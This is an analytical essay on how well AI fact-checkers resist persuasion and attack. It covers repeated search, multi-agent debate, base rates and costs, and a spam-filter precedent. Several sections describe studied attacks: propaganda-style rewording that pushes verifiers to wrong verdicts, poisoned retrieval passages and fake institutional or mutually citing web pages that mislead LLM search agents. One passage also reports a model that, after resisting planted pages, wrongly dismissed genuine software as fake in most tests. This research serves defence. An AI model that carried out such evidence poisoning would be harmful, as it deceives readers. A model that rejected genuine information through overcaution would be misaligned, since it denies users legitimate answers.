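Some claims take more than one search to check. Pavlíček and colleagues use the made-up example "The founder of Acme was born in France". The evidence is split across three sources, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. A search for the original claim could easily miss the third source, because it mentions neither Acme nor its founder. An agent can search for the founder first, then for Mira's birthplace, then for Alder's location. But if it gets the founder wrong, every later search will be based on the wrong person.

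To test whether repeated searching helps, researchers ran 293 claims from the datasets FEVER, FEVER 2.0 (its adversarial successor) and AVeriTeC through a model with 9 billion parameters. In the easy version of the test, the program searched a small collection built from the annotators' evidence. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Even so, the fact-checker answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, and it had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model gave that answer, and in the other 18 automatic rules overturned its definite verdict. On AVeriTeC, these rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%.

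In the hard version, the program had to search about twenty million Wikipedia passages or a large archive of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, roughly the amount Usmanova and colleagues gained by supplying gold evidence. Both results suggest that having to search for evidence lowers a fact-checker's accuracy by around 20 points. But even when searching was easy, this small model got about a third of the real-world claims wrong.

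Agents that searched repeatedly did not recover those points. In the easy version, they used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain. The agent that chose its own search tools also showed no clear gain on 714 further Wikipedia claims. However, a 9-billion-parameter model may just be bad at investigating. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier work in which a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER. That makes sense if one Wikipedia search is usually enough to check a FEVER claim but not a political one.

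### Arguing over the evidence

Another approach is to have several models argue. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ED2D, a system built from prompted copies of GPT-4o. One team of four agents argues that a claim is true, and another team of four argues that it is false. The program picks out up to five people, things or concepts in the claim, looks them up on Wikipedia and labels each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. The debaters use these passages in an open round of argument. A panel of judges then scores the two sides on five qualities, including factuality and the reliability of sources. The two scores for each quality must add up to seven, so the sides cannot tie and ED2D has to give a verdict on every claim, even when Wikipedia has nothing useful.

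Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had covered between January and June 2025. ED2D classified 77.9% correctly, compared with 74.1% for the same debate without Wikipedia and 69.4% for a single GPT-4o prompt with evidence. RoBERTa, a far smaller model fine-tuned to classify text, reached 75.3% without retrieving evidence, only about 12 fewer correct claims than ED2D got with its debaters, judges and evidence.

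ED2D accepted 49 of the 252 false claims (19%) and rejected 50 of the 196 true ones (26%). These errors matter more because ED2D also explains its verdicts to readers. When it correctly rejected a false claim, its explanation raised readers' accuracy from 64% to 80%. When it wrongly accepted one, reading its debate lowered their accuracy from 60% to 42%. Readers who saw the Snopes article as well as the debate reached 68%, while those who saw only the article reached 81%. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but readers clearly did worse with a persuasive case for a wrong verdict than with no verdict.

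Having models argue over a claim may not be more accurate than asking one model several times. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared procedures on 300 AVeriTeC claims, giving each procedure the same evidence. A single 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims. Asking it five times and taking the majority verdict raised that to 196. In a third procedure, a "tribunal" of models proposed findings for and against each claim, a program checked their quotations, and another model reviewed what the quotations established. The tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 claims, because it declined to decide on almost half. When the researchers used the single model's verdict wherever the tribunal didn't reach one, they got 195 right, about the same as majority voting and with a similar amount of computation.

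A larger model in the same family, with 27 billion parameters, was right on only 156 claims, mostly because it also declined to give a verdict more often. Declining can be correct when evidence is missing, but the models and the tribunal still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims after the researchers removed the relevant evidence. Some of those verdicts may have been right because the models had learned the facts in training. An abstention does little harm to a persuader, however, since its claim still avoids a "false" label.

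### Remembered claims and opponents that adapt

A benchmark can overstate a fact-checker's ability if the model already knows the answers. Researchers try to prevent this by using claims published after the model's training data ends, as Han and colleagues did. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from the last three months of 2025 and found that this method only partly works. Some new claims concern old events or established policies, and others combine several facts the model has already learned. One 2025 claim from Snopes, for example, was that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air, which scientists had studied long before.

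A good score on claims that have already been fact-checked is weak evidence of how an automated fact-checker would do on claims about something that happened yesterday. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had already covered and 76% of those that none had. Certified fact-checkers may choose narratives that are easier to refute, so earlier coverage might not explain the whole gap, but a persuader can still choose narratives that none of them have covered.

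Even a test with entirely new claims measures a fact-checker's average accuracy on a fixed set, while a persuader can pick the claims that get through. If a persuader has ten false claims that would serve its purpose equally well, and ED2D's 19% miss rate applies to each independently, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. Errors on related claims are rarely independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 19%. The persuader can also get more attempts by rewording each claim persuasively.

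Newer benchmarks include some attempts to mislead the fact-checker. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a 2026 competition on claims that combine images and text, in which the evidence included adversarial and irrelevant material. That material was still fixed and did not change in response to the fact-checker. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, argue that evaluations should measure the risk from attackers with a given budget as well as accuracy on a fixed test.

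### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people already use chatbots to check things, and some recent tests are encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test run with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

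The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel, they did not challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers, while the relevant links on 18 of 120 pages of search results offered only false information. The remaining chatbot answers were mixed. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories.

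These are good results, but all 30 questions concerned false stories, so we can't tell how often the chatbots would have rejected a true one. NewsGuard had also fact-checked every story, so the chatbots may have had help from those fact-checks. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) notes that NewsGuard's earlier monitoring found chatbots repeating false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. The rate has dropped since then, but the questions and scoring may differ too much for us to treat the whole drop as progress.

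Chatbots did worse on practical questions about voting. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of answers in an October sample were wrong or outdated on a stated fact, and that 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go on the wrong day. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's report on the findings, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit behind the analysis says the ordinary web version gave comparable results.

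Other election tests give quite different numbers, partly because some count errors per claim and others per answer. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. A chatbot with a 97% chance of getting each claim right would have an error in 37% of its answers if each answer contained 15 claims.

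### Agents and AI-written notes

Professional fact-checkers can get more out of the technology by building a fact-checking agent. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, ran one overnight on 82 photos from the social network X. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026), he calls the results brilliant. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview indicating that they met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, although the Xbox version did not come out until 2005.

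Caulfield expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. He says humans need to validate the results. He doesn't report an error rate, but his examples suggest that the small models in the search experiments are a poor guide to what a well-built agent can now do. Many of the checks relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. This is sensible, but it would help less against a persuader that keeps inventing new stories.

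In 2025, the social platform X began letting AI programs draft Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under posts. Human volunteers rate the drafts, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This rule guards against partisan spin, but perhaps not against a plausible mistake that both sides accept. An AI program trained on these ratings would be rewarded for convincing the raters, so it would itself be a kind of persuader.

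### When most posts are true

A platform that checked every post would face a problem that benchmarks hide. Suppose 1% of a million posts are false, and a fact-checker is right 95% of the time on both true and false posts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 false posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 true ones. Only 16% of its flags are correct:

9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 49,500) ≈ 0.16

If the same program, with the same error rates, checked a collection like the one human fact-checkers build, where about 92% of claims are not true, more than 99% of its flags would be correct.

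The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the flags on the million posts to be correct. At ED2D's error rates on the Snopes claims, only about 3% of flags would be correct. That estimate is probably too low, because ordinary posts should be easier to clear than claims that Snopes thought worth investigating.

Checking only the posts most likely to be false also helps. If a platform first narrowed the posts to a group in which 20% were false, 83% of the 95%-accurate program's flags would be correct. But any false post left out of that group would go unchecked, and a persuader would try to write posts that look too harmless to select.

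### Seconds and dollars per claim

The winning system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored 0.33 and took 54 seconds per claim. The fastest system took 7 seconds per claim but scored 0.20. Caulfield's agent took about six minutes per photo, assuming it ran for eight hours overnight, though one photo can involve several claims.

At 54 seconds each, a million posts would take 15,000 hours of computing. If the hardware rents for $1 an hour, that is $15,000, or 1.5 cents per post. If a person paid $30 an hour spends five minutes reviewing each of the 59,000 flags, the review costs about $147,500, almost ten times as much as the computing. Halving the false alarms would save about $62,000, enough to cover the extra computing for a program that took five times as long per post. These prices are assumed, but they suggest that a platform should worry more about false alarms than about computing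 time. Extra searches or debaters are worth paying for only if they reduce errors, and in the experiments with small models they often didn't.

Checking a live conversation is harder. The persuaders in the 2026 experiments made about 37 claims in 14 minutes. At 54 seconds per claim, one machine would need 33 minutes to check them, while three machines in parallel could keep up. The 7-second system could finish in under five minutes on one machine, but with worse results. Either way, a persuader that writes its reply in less than a second will usually have made its next few claims before the system finishes checking the first.

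## Rewording, planted sources and the evidence a fact-checker relies on

Slow checking and false alarms would be problems for a fact-checker even if nobody were trying to fool it. An opponent who wants a false claim to pass can also reword the claim, keep the search from finding the evidence, or publish their own evidence.

### Where an opponent can interfere

Most research on attacks against fact-checkers concerns the claim, probably because opponents always control their own words. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, counts 38 kinds of attack on the claim and 13 on the evidence. Those on the claim range from typos to sentences that blend facts from several sources. Some of the most effective attacks force the fact-checker to reason. Claims that depend on whether one group belongs to a larger one produced wrong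 verdicts more than 80% of the time, though that test dates from 2020.

Rewording also makes evidence harder to find, because fact-checkers often search for the claim's own words. In one experiment in the survey, a search tool found 90% of the relevant documents for the original claims, but 72% after the claims were rewritten in conversational English. Replacing names with general terms also makes the search less precise. An opponent can instead leave the claim unchanged and push their own pages up the search results. Wei and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of attack in their survey of AI and misinformation.

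An opponent can interfere with the evidence by writing new articles or removing an inconvenient detail from a genuine one. Liu and colleagues report that verifiers lost accuracy as researchers added more fabricated articles, and that claims with too little genuine evidence were especially easy to corrupt. They also note that finding more of the right documents doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

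### Fifteen ways to reword a claim

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues measured how persuasive rewording affects verifiers that are otherwise quite accurate. They used true and false claims from the Wikipedia benchmarks FEVER and FEVEROUS, leaving out those labelled "not enough information". A language model with 7 billion parameters rewrote each test claim using 23 techniques from a catalogue of propaganda methods, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism, attacks on someone's reputation and vague wording.

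Rewording a claim had to leave its truth unchanged. To test this, a trained reviewer judged 690 rewritten claims against the evidence without seeing the originals. The researchers then dropped eight techniques that failed too often. Appeals to fear, for instance, left 28 of 30 claims impossible to check. With the other 15 techniques, the reviewer's verdict matched the original label 90% of the time. Most of the mismatched claims had become too vague or subjective to judge, and fewer than 2% had switched between true and false.

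Leite and colleagues tested three verifiers: RoBERTa, the small text classifier that did well on the Snopes claims, and two language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They fine-tuned all three on unaltered claims. They gave each verifier either the claim alone or the claim with gold evidence.

The researchers also compared two opponents. One picks a technique at random. The other can query the verifier, so it tries all 15 versions of a claim and sends the one that pushes the verifier furthest towards the wrong answer. With gold evidence, the verifiers' accuracy was:

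| Verifier | Benchmark | Original claims | Random technique | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | FEVER | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa | FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 | FEVER | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 | FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral | FEVER | 91.4% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral | FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Typos, synonyms, neutral paraphrases and translation into German and back lowered accuracy less than persuasive rewording did, and never by more than 10 points when the verifier had gold evidence. Persuasive rewording made the claims only slightly longer on average, so length doesn't explain the difference. Persuasive rewordings by a second language model lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVEROUS by almost exactly as much as the first model's did.

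The worst-case figures are far below the 50% that guessing would get, because the opponent keeps only the version that fails. Much of that collapse comes simply from having 15 attempts. On FEVER, a random technique got RoBERTa to accept 7% of the false claims it had originally caught. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 66% of the time:

1 − 0.93¹⁵ ≈ 0.66

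The actual figure was 76%. On FEVEROUS, where a random technique worked 3.9% of the time, the same calculation gives 45%, and the actual figure was 43%. This opponent just kept trying and didn't learn from the verdicts the way a trained persuader would.

The worst case in the table also counts true claims that the opponent got the verifier to reject. An opponent who only wants false claims accepted succeeds less often, since RoBERTa still caught 24% of the false claims it had originally caught on FEVER, and 57% on FEVEROUS. But propaganda also commonly aims to discredit true reports, and in the worst case the opponent got the verifier to reject true claims almost every time.

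### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Gold evidence changed the kind of mistake RoBERTa made. These are its error rates when the opponent chose techniques at random, counting only claims it had judged correctly before the rewording:

| Error | Benchmark | Claim alone | With gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | FEVER | 31% | 7% |
| False claim accepted | FEVEROUS | 32% | 4% |
| True claim rejected | FEVER | 22% | 39% |
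| True claim rejected | FEVEROUS | 30% | 45% |

Gold evidence helped RoBERTa tell true claims from false ones even after the claims were reworded. It didn't just make RoBERTa more likely to call any claim false, as the misinformation warning did to Gemini in Kanaan and colleagues' experiment. Leite and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the verifier gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. This measure doesn't depend on the verifier's cutoff between "true" and "false". On the reworded claims, gold evidence raised it from 0.745 to 0.862 on FEVER and from 0.597 to 0.870 on FEVEROUS. But RoBERTa's cutoff was badly placed for reworded claims, so it rejected far too many true ones.

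Moving the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more false claims through. It couldn't undo all the damage from the rewording, because the same measure had been 0.979 on FEVER before it.

The false alarms probably occurred because a verifier with evidence checks whether the claim matches that evidence. If someone adds an appeal to patriotism to a true statement, nothing in a Wikipedia article matches the appeal. A careful reader would ignore the appeal and check the fact. RoBERTa seems to have treated the mismatch as a sign of falsehood, and it could not answer "not enough information".

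This is a problem even without an opponent, because people often post true things in an outraged or partisan tone. If all of the million posts in the earlier example, 1% of them false, used these techniques, and RoBERTa made errors at the same rates as on FEVER with gold evidence, only about 2% of the posts it flagged would actually be false.

### Why vagueness does the most damage

Vague wording got 38% of false claims past RoBERTa on FEVER, even with gold evidence, and 15% on FEVEROUS. Repeating part of the claim came next on FEVER, at 25%, while slogans did best on FEVEROUS, at 18%. Attacking someone's reputation or changing the subject never got more than 4% past. Those tactics add material around the claim but leave the false statement in place, so the evidence can still contradict it.

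Vagueness changes the statement itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 3.5 percent directly contradicts a post that says unemployment was six percent, but whether it contradicts a post that says unemployment was high depends on what counts as high. A cautious tone had a similar but smaller effect in the experiment on scientific tables.

Vague wording also makes the evidence harder to find. Leite and colleagues measured how much of the gold evidence appeared in the first five search results. With a search program that matches words, a random technique cut this share by 16 to 17 percentage points, while vague wording cut it by 53 to 56. With one that compares meanings, a random technique cut it by 8 to 12 points and vague wording by 42 to 45. A fact-checker that had to find its own evidence would therefore probably do worse than the accuracy figures suggest.

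More evidence may help fact-checkers resist vague wording. FEVEROUS supplies about four pieces of evidence per claim and FEVER fewer than two, and vague wording worked less than half as often on FEVEROUS. But FEVEROUS claims are also about three times as long, so more of their details may survive the rewording.

A persuader that gave up specific claims for vague ones to get past a fact-checker might convince fewer readers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models persuaded people mainly by making many specific claims. Leite and colleagues didn't test whether people found the reworded claims convincing.

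The tests also didn't include the leading models of 2026, which may be much better at separating a fact from the rhetoric around it. The reviewer could still settle 28 of 30 vague claims with the available evidence, so a good enough verifier should be able to settle most of them too. But a stronger model might also write more damaging versions of the claims. Fine-tuning on the benchmarks doesn't seem to cause the weakness, because a version of Llama 3 without that fine-tuning fell from 89.3% to 77.1% and 15.3% on FEVER.

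The verifiers had also trained only on unaltered claims. Training on reworded claims might help a lot, though Aarnes and Setty's results with altered numbers suggest that it would help less against techniques missing from the training. The worst-case results are for a small verifier not trained against this kind of opponent.

### When the opponent supplies the evidence

Gold evidence protects a verifier only if it is genuine. A fact-checker that searches the open web reads pages that anyone could have published.

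Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, planted a few false passages in the collections that fact-checkers searched, about one in every million passages. Across 11 models, this reversed an average of 86% of verdicts. When the models also had genuine evidence pointing the other way, it still reversed 80% of verdicts from open models, 67% from reasoning models and 65% from commercial ones. When Llama 3.3 70B read ten passages per claim, one planted passage reversed 43% to 58% of its verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and five reversed 73% to 85%. These figures exclude cases where the model switched to "not enough information".

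Fact-checkers that split a claim into smaller questions and search for each one resisted attack somewhat better. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, DEFAME and InFact, on real claims from AVeriTeC. An older attack aimed at the whole claim reversed 57% of a simple fact-checker's verdicts, but only 42% of DEFAME's and 45% of InFact's.

That advantage shrank when He and colleagues aimed the planted evidence at the smaller questions. They added about eight passages to an average of 823 genuine ones, which reversed 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46% of InFact's. The planted passages made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved but only 25% of what InFact retrieved, so an opponent can mislead a fact-checker without supplying most of its evidence.

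The attack also exploited the reasons that the fact-checkers gave for their verdicts. It was up to 12 percentage points more effective when those reasons showed which points had mattered most. Hiding the reasons could weaken the attack, but readers need them to judge whether a verdict is sound.

He and colleagues tried several defences. Rewording the claim before checking it helped only a little. Filtering out suspiciously similar passages helped more, but the attack still reversed 26% of DEFAME's verdicts and 27% of InFact's. Both fact-checkers ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

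Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, give some reason to expect that. They put false pages into the search results of 13 more recent models and counted how often each model recommended the product or service the pages promoted. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Recommending a product is a different task from giving a verdict on a claim, but both require the model to make a similar judgment about its sources.

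Cheaper models were usually easier to fool than larger models in the same family. GPT-5.4 nano was fooled 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 was fooled 12.5% of the time. An organisation checking millions of posts would be tempted to use the cheaper models because they cost less to run.

Hiding text in a page where only software would read it hardly ever worked, perhaps because developers have trained models to ignore concealed instructions. Pages that looked like good evidence did much better. One page that imitated an institution succeeded 14% of the time on average, compared with 25% for three pages that seemed to agree independently and 37% for a set of pages that cited one another.

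All these experiments assume that the opponent's pages reach the fact-checker, but getting them there is often the hard part. Chen and colleagues placed their pages directly in the results.

Planted evidence can also be true. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the usual defenses detect errors, so they miss a set of accurate passages that all favor one side. The prosecutor in the Bayesian persuasion example got twice as many people convicted as were guilty, without lying. An opponent who chooses which true reports the fact-checker sees could do something similar. AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking is useful here, but a fact-checker can apply it only if its search also finds evidence for the other side.

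### Propaganda that chatbots retrieve

Unreliable pages already reach AI systems through ordinary searches. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers about risky medical treatments with and without Google Search. When searching changed the answer, the agent usually became more favorable to the treatment, often after reading anecdotal blogs.

Some governments try to exploit this. *Дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarises research by the think tank Demos on how five AI models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

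The problem may be worst on topics that reputable outlets haven't covered, known as data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, reports how Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large answered questions about stories found mainly on Kremlin-aligned sites. Each model repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers, but Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral.

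One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral answered it eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and said it had found no independent confirmation. Repeating a claim with that kind of warning may still inform the reader well, so the 70% figure makes Claude look worse than it was.

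In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) give a less alarming picture. They collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the answers were generally factual, and these citations did not increase before the election. The Pravda network, a group of sites that many people suspect of writing for chatbots, accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

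The two investigations differ mainly in their questions. GDI chose topics on which propaganda had little competition. The Latvian investigation used questions that voters might ask, and there hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. For ordinary questions, the language of the search seems to matter more than secret networks. A persuader free to choose its claims would choose ones on topics like GDI's.

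### What each defence makes the opponent control

A fact-checker can require evidence that is hard to fake, even though it can't stop people from publishing false pages. The defences differ in what the opponent would have to control to get past them.

Three articles making the same claim are much stronger evidence than one, but only if they don't share an origin. Suppose an opponent has a 10% chance of getting a false report into any one news outlet. If three outlets each investigate the story for themselves, the chance of getting it into all three is 0.1%. If all three copy the same news agency, it is still 10%.

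Models often fail to make this distinction. Chen and colleagues found that the attack on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three, although the same opponent had written them all. Repeating one source had almost no effect, so the model did discount obvious copies. In the Volnoye case, Claude found reports from Sputnik and TASS and correctly noticed that both relied on the same ministry.

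A fact-checker could trace each report to its origin and count the distinct origins, but the persuader can omit the origin that several reports share. On a topic with little published information (a data void), there may also be no independent source to find.

**Source reputation.** If a fact-checker trusts only established sites, its opponent has to get into one of them or convincingly imitate one. Pages that imitated institutions' sites fooled Gemini 3 Flash 27% of the time, and 32 percentage points more often when Chen and colleagues ran it inside a popular agent program, OpenClaw, with its default settings. The same settings made two other models less vulnerable, so a safeguard that works with one model may not work with another.

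Blocking bad sites is easier than deciding which ones to trust, but it may not change the verdict. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one answer with it. Yet a similar number of answers agreed with the claim, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, a story can easily reach the model through a site that isn't on the list, and reputable outlets often quote state propaganda.

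**Signed provenance.** C2PA, a technical standard from an industry coalition, lets a camera or editing program attach a record of an image's origin and edits. The camera or program signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and changing the image or the record invalidates the signature. To forge a record, a persuader has to control a key or a device that holds one.

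*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image that passes the C2PA check as an unedited photo from a Google phone.

Even a perfect signature would show only where something came from. A genuine photo of one war can carry a caption about another, and a camera will sign a picture of a staged scene. A signed release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics would prove that the Bureau had published the 3.5 percent figure, so a page imitating the Bureau would fail the check, but the Bureau could still have counted wrong. *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) similarly argues that provenance makes publishers more transparent and accountable but leaves people to decide what to believe.

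A missing signature means even less, because plenty of honest material has none. That makes provenance better at defending real footage than at exposing fakes. The Japanese columnist 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, describes C2PA moving towards defending real footage, using wartime Ukraine as the example. But signing can put honest sources at risk. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, relays a warning from the human rights group WITNESS about a filmmaker whose C2PA software has her name and email address. If she sends footage to a journalist anonymously, its provenance record could identify her.

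Google's SynthID adds a watermark to the output of AI models. In text, it slightly shifts the model's choice of words to leave a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can recognise. In images, it changes the pixels in ways people can't see. To avoid detection, an opponent needs a model that doesn't add a watermark or a way to remove the watermark.

Watermarks in AI-generated text are easy to avoid or weaken. Leite and colleagues reworded claims with a free 7-billion-parameter model, which anyone can run without a watermark. Translating or thoroughly rewriting a text also weakens the watermark's pattern. Short factual sentences are hard to watermark at all, because there are few other ways to write "3.5 percent" without changing the fact.

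A watermark also doesn't show whether a text is true, since an accurate AI-written summary of the unemployment figures would carry the same mark as a false one. Masnick similarly objects that the text watermark Anthropic introduced under EU rules labels people writing in a second language the same way as propagandists, because it only shows that AI was used. Fact-checkers could still use watermarks as a clue to whether sources are independent. If three apparently unrelated local news sites all carry the same company's watermark, a fact-checker has reason to check whether one person is behind them.

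A fact-checker can decline to rule on a vague claim until it gives a figure, a place or a date. The persuader must then either make a claim that evidence can contradict or go without a "true" verdict. This addresses the most damaging kind of rewording and needs no cooperation from publishers or camera makers.

An uncertain verdict might still satisfy an opponent who wants to discredit a true report. In He and colleagues' experiment, planted evidence reversed 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and changed another 13% to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". For InFact, 19% of verdicts changed to one of those two labels.

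A model that refuses too readily can also reject genuine information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the 13 models tested by Chen and colleagues that was never fooled by the planted pages. But when asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, using genuine search results, it dismissed the real software or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4 mini gave sensible answers in all ten, but recommended a made-up add-on in all ten once the planted pages appeared.

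A fact-checker that refused every vague claim would also refuse claims it could check, since Leite and colleagues' reviewer could settle nearly all of the vague claims with the right evidence. It could instead list the plausible meanings of a claim, check each one, and refuse a verdict only when the answers differ. It would then rate "Unemployment was high in February 2020" false if every reasonable threshold for "high" was above the actual rate of 3.5 percent, and otherwise ask the user what "high" meant.

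## Spam filtering as a precedent

The attacks in those experiments lasted a round or two. Spammers and email providers have been adapting to each other since the 1990s, so their history shows how a much longer contest can go. A spam filter is a kind of verifier, although it judges whether the recipient would want a message rather than whether the message is true. A miss is spam that reaches the inbox, and a false alarm is a legitimate email that the filter keeps out.

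### Three decades of moves

Early filters relied on handwritten rules, such as blocking any message that contained a particular phrase. Spammers could simply avoid the phrase. In the late 1990s researchers began training filters on examples instead, usually with a method called naive Bayes, which gives each word a score:

score = ln(share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate email containing it)

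If "refund" appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate email, it scores ln 8, or about +2.1. If "seminar" appears in 0.5% of spam and 4% of legitimate email, it scores −2.1. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a cutoff.

When a spam filter scores messages by the words they contain, a spammer can cancel out "refund" by adding "seminar". *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how such filters worked well until spammers began padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Filter makers learned to detect those tricks, and spammers found others. In the mid-2000s, many spammers put their text inside images, which word-counting filters couldn't read. Providers responded with software that could read the images or recognise near-copies of them.

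Other defences were based on who sent the message. Providers shared lists of internet addresses that had sent spam, so spammers sent it from other people's hacked computers. Spammers could also forge the sender's name, because the original email system had no way to check it. Three standards now mostly fix this. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message cryptographically. With DMARC, the receiving provider checks that the domain the reader sees matches one that passed either test, and the domain's owner specifies how to handle messages that fail.

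Content filters kept improving as well. Gmail's filter was using a neural network by 2015, according to The Verge's *Google's AI is warming up for world domination by killing inbox spam*. By 2019 a newer system was blocking another 100 million spam messages a day, though a Google product manager told The Verge that the last of the spam was getting harder to catch. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that a language model introduced in 2024 blocked 20% more spam than before.

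Researchers from Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that, by April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam in their collection and 14% of the emails impersonating colleagues or business partners. The lead researcher told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to fix typos and grammar, not to change their strategy. The collection contained only emails that Barracuda had detected, so the estimates exclude any that got past its filters.

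### When an edit is worth its cost

Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game. The spammer gains if a message gets through but loses something with each edit, partly because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. The spammer looks for the edits that would get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery.

Suppose delivery is worth 5 units to a spammer and each edit costs 2. Two edits cost 4, which leaves a profit of 1. Three edits cost 6, so the spammer has no reason to attack a filter that takes three edits to fool.

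The filter could force the third edit by giving innocent words less credit. If a message is 4 points above the cutoff and "seminar" and similar words each take off 2.1, two are enough to get it through. If they take off only 1.5 each, the spammer needs three. Lowering the cutoff would also work, but it would block more legitimate email. The defence depends on the cost of each edit staying high. If a language model cut that cost from 2 units to 0.1, the spammer could make as many as 49 edits and still gain.

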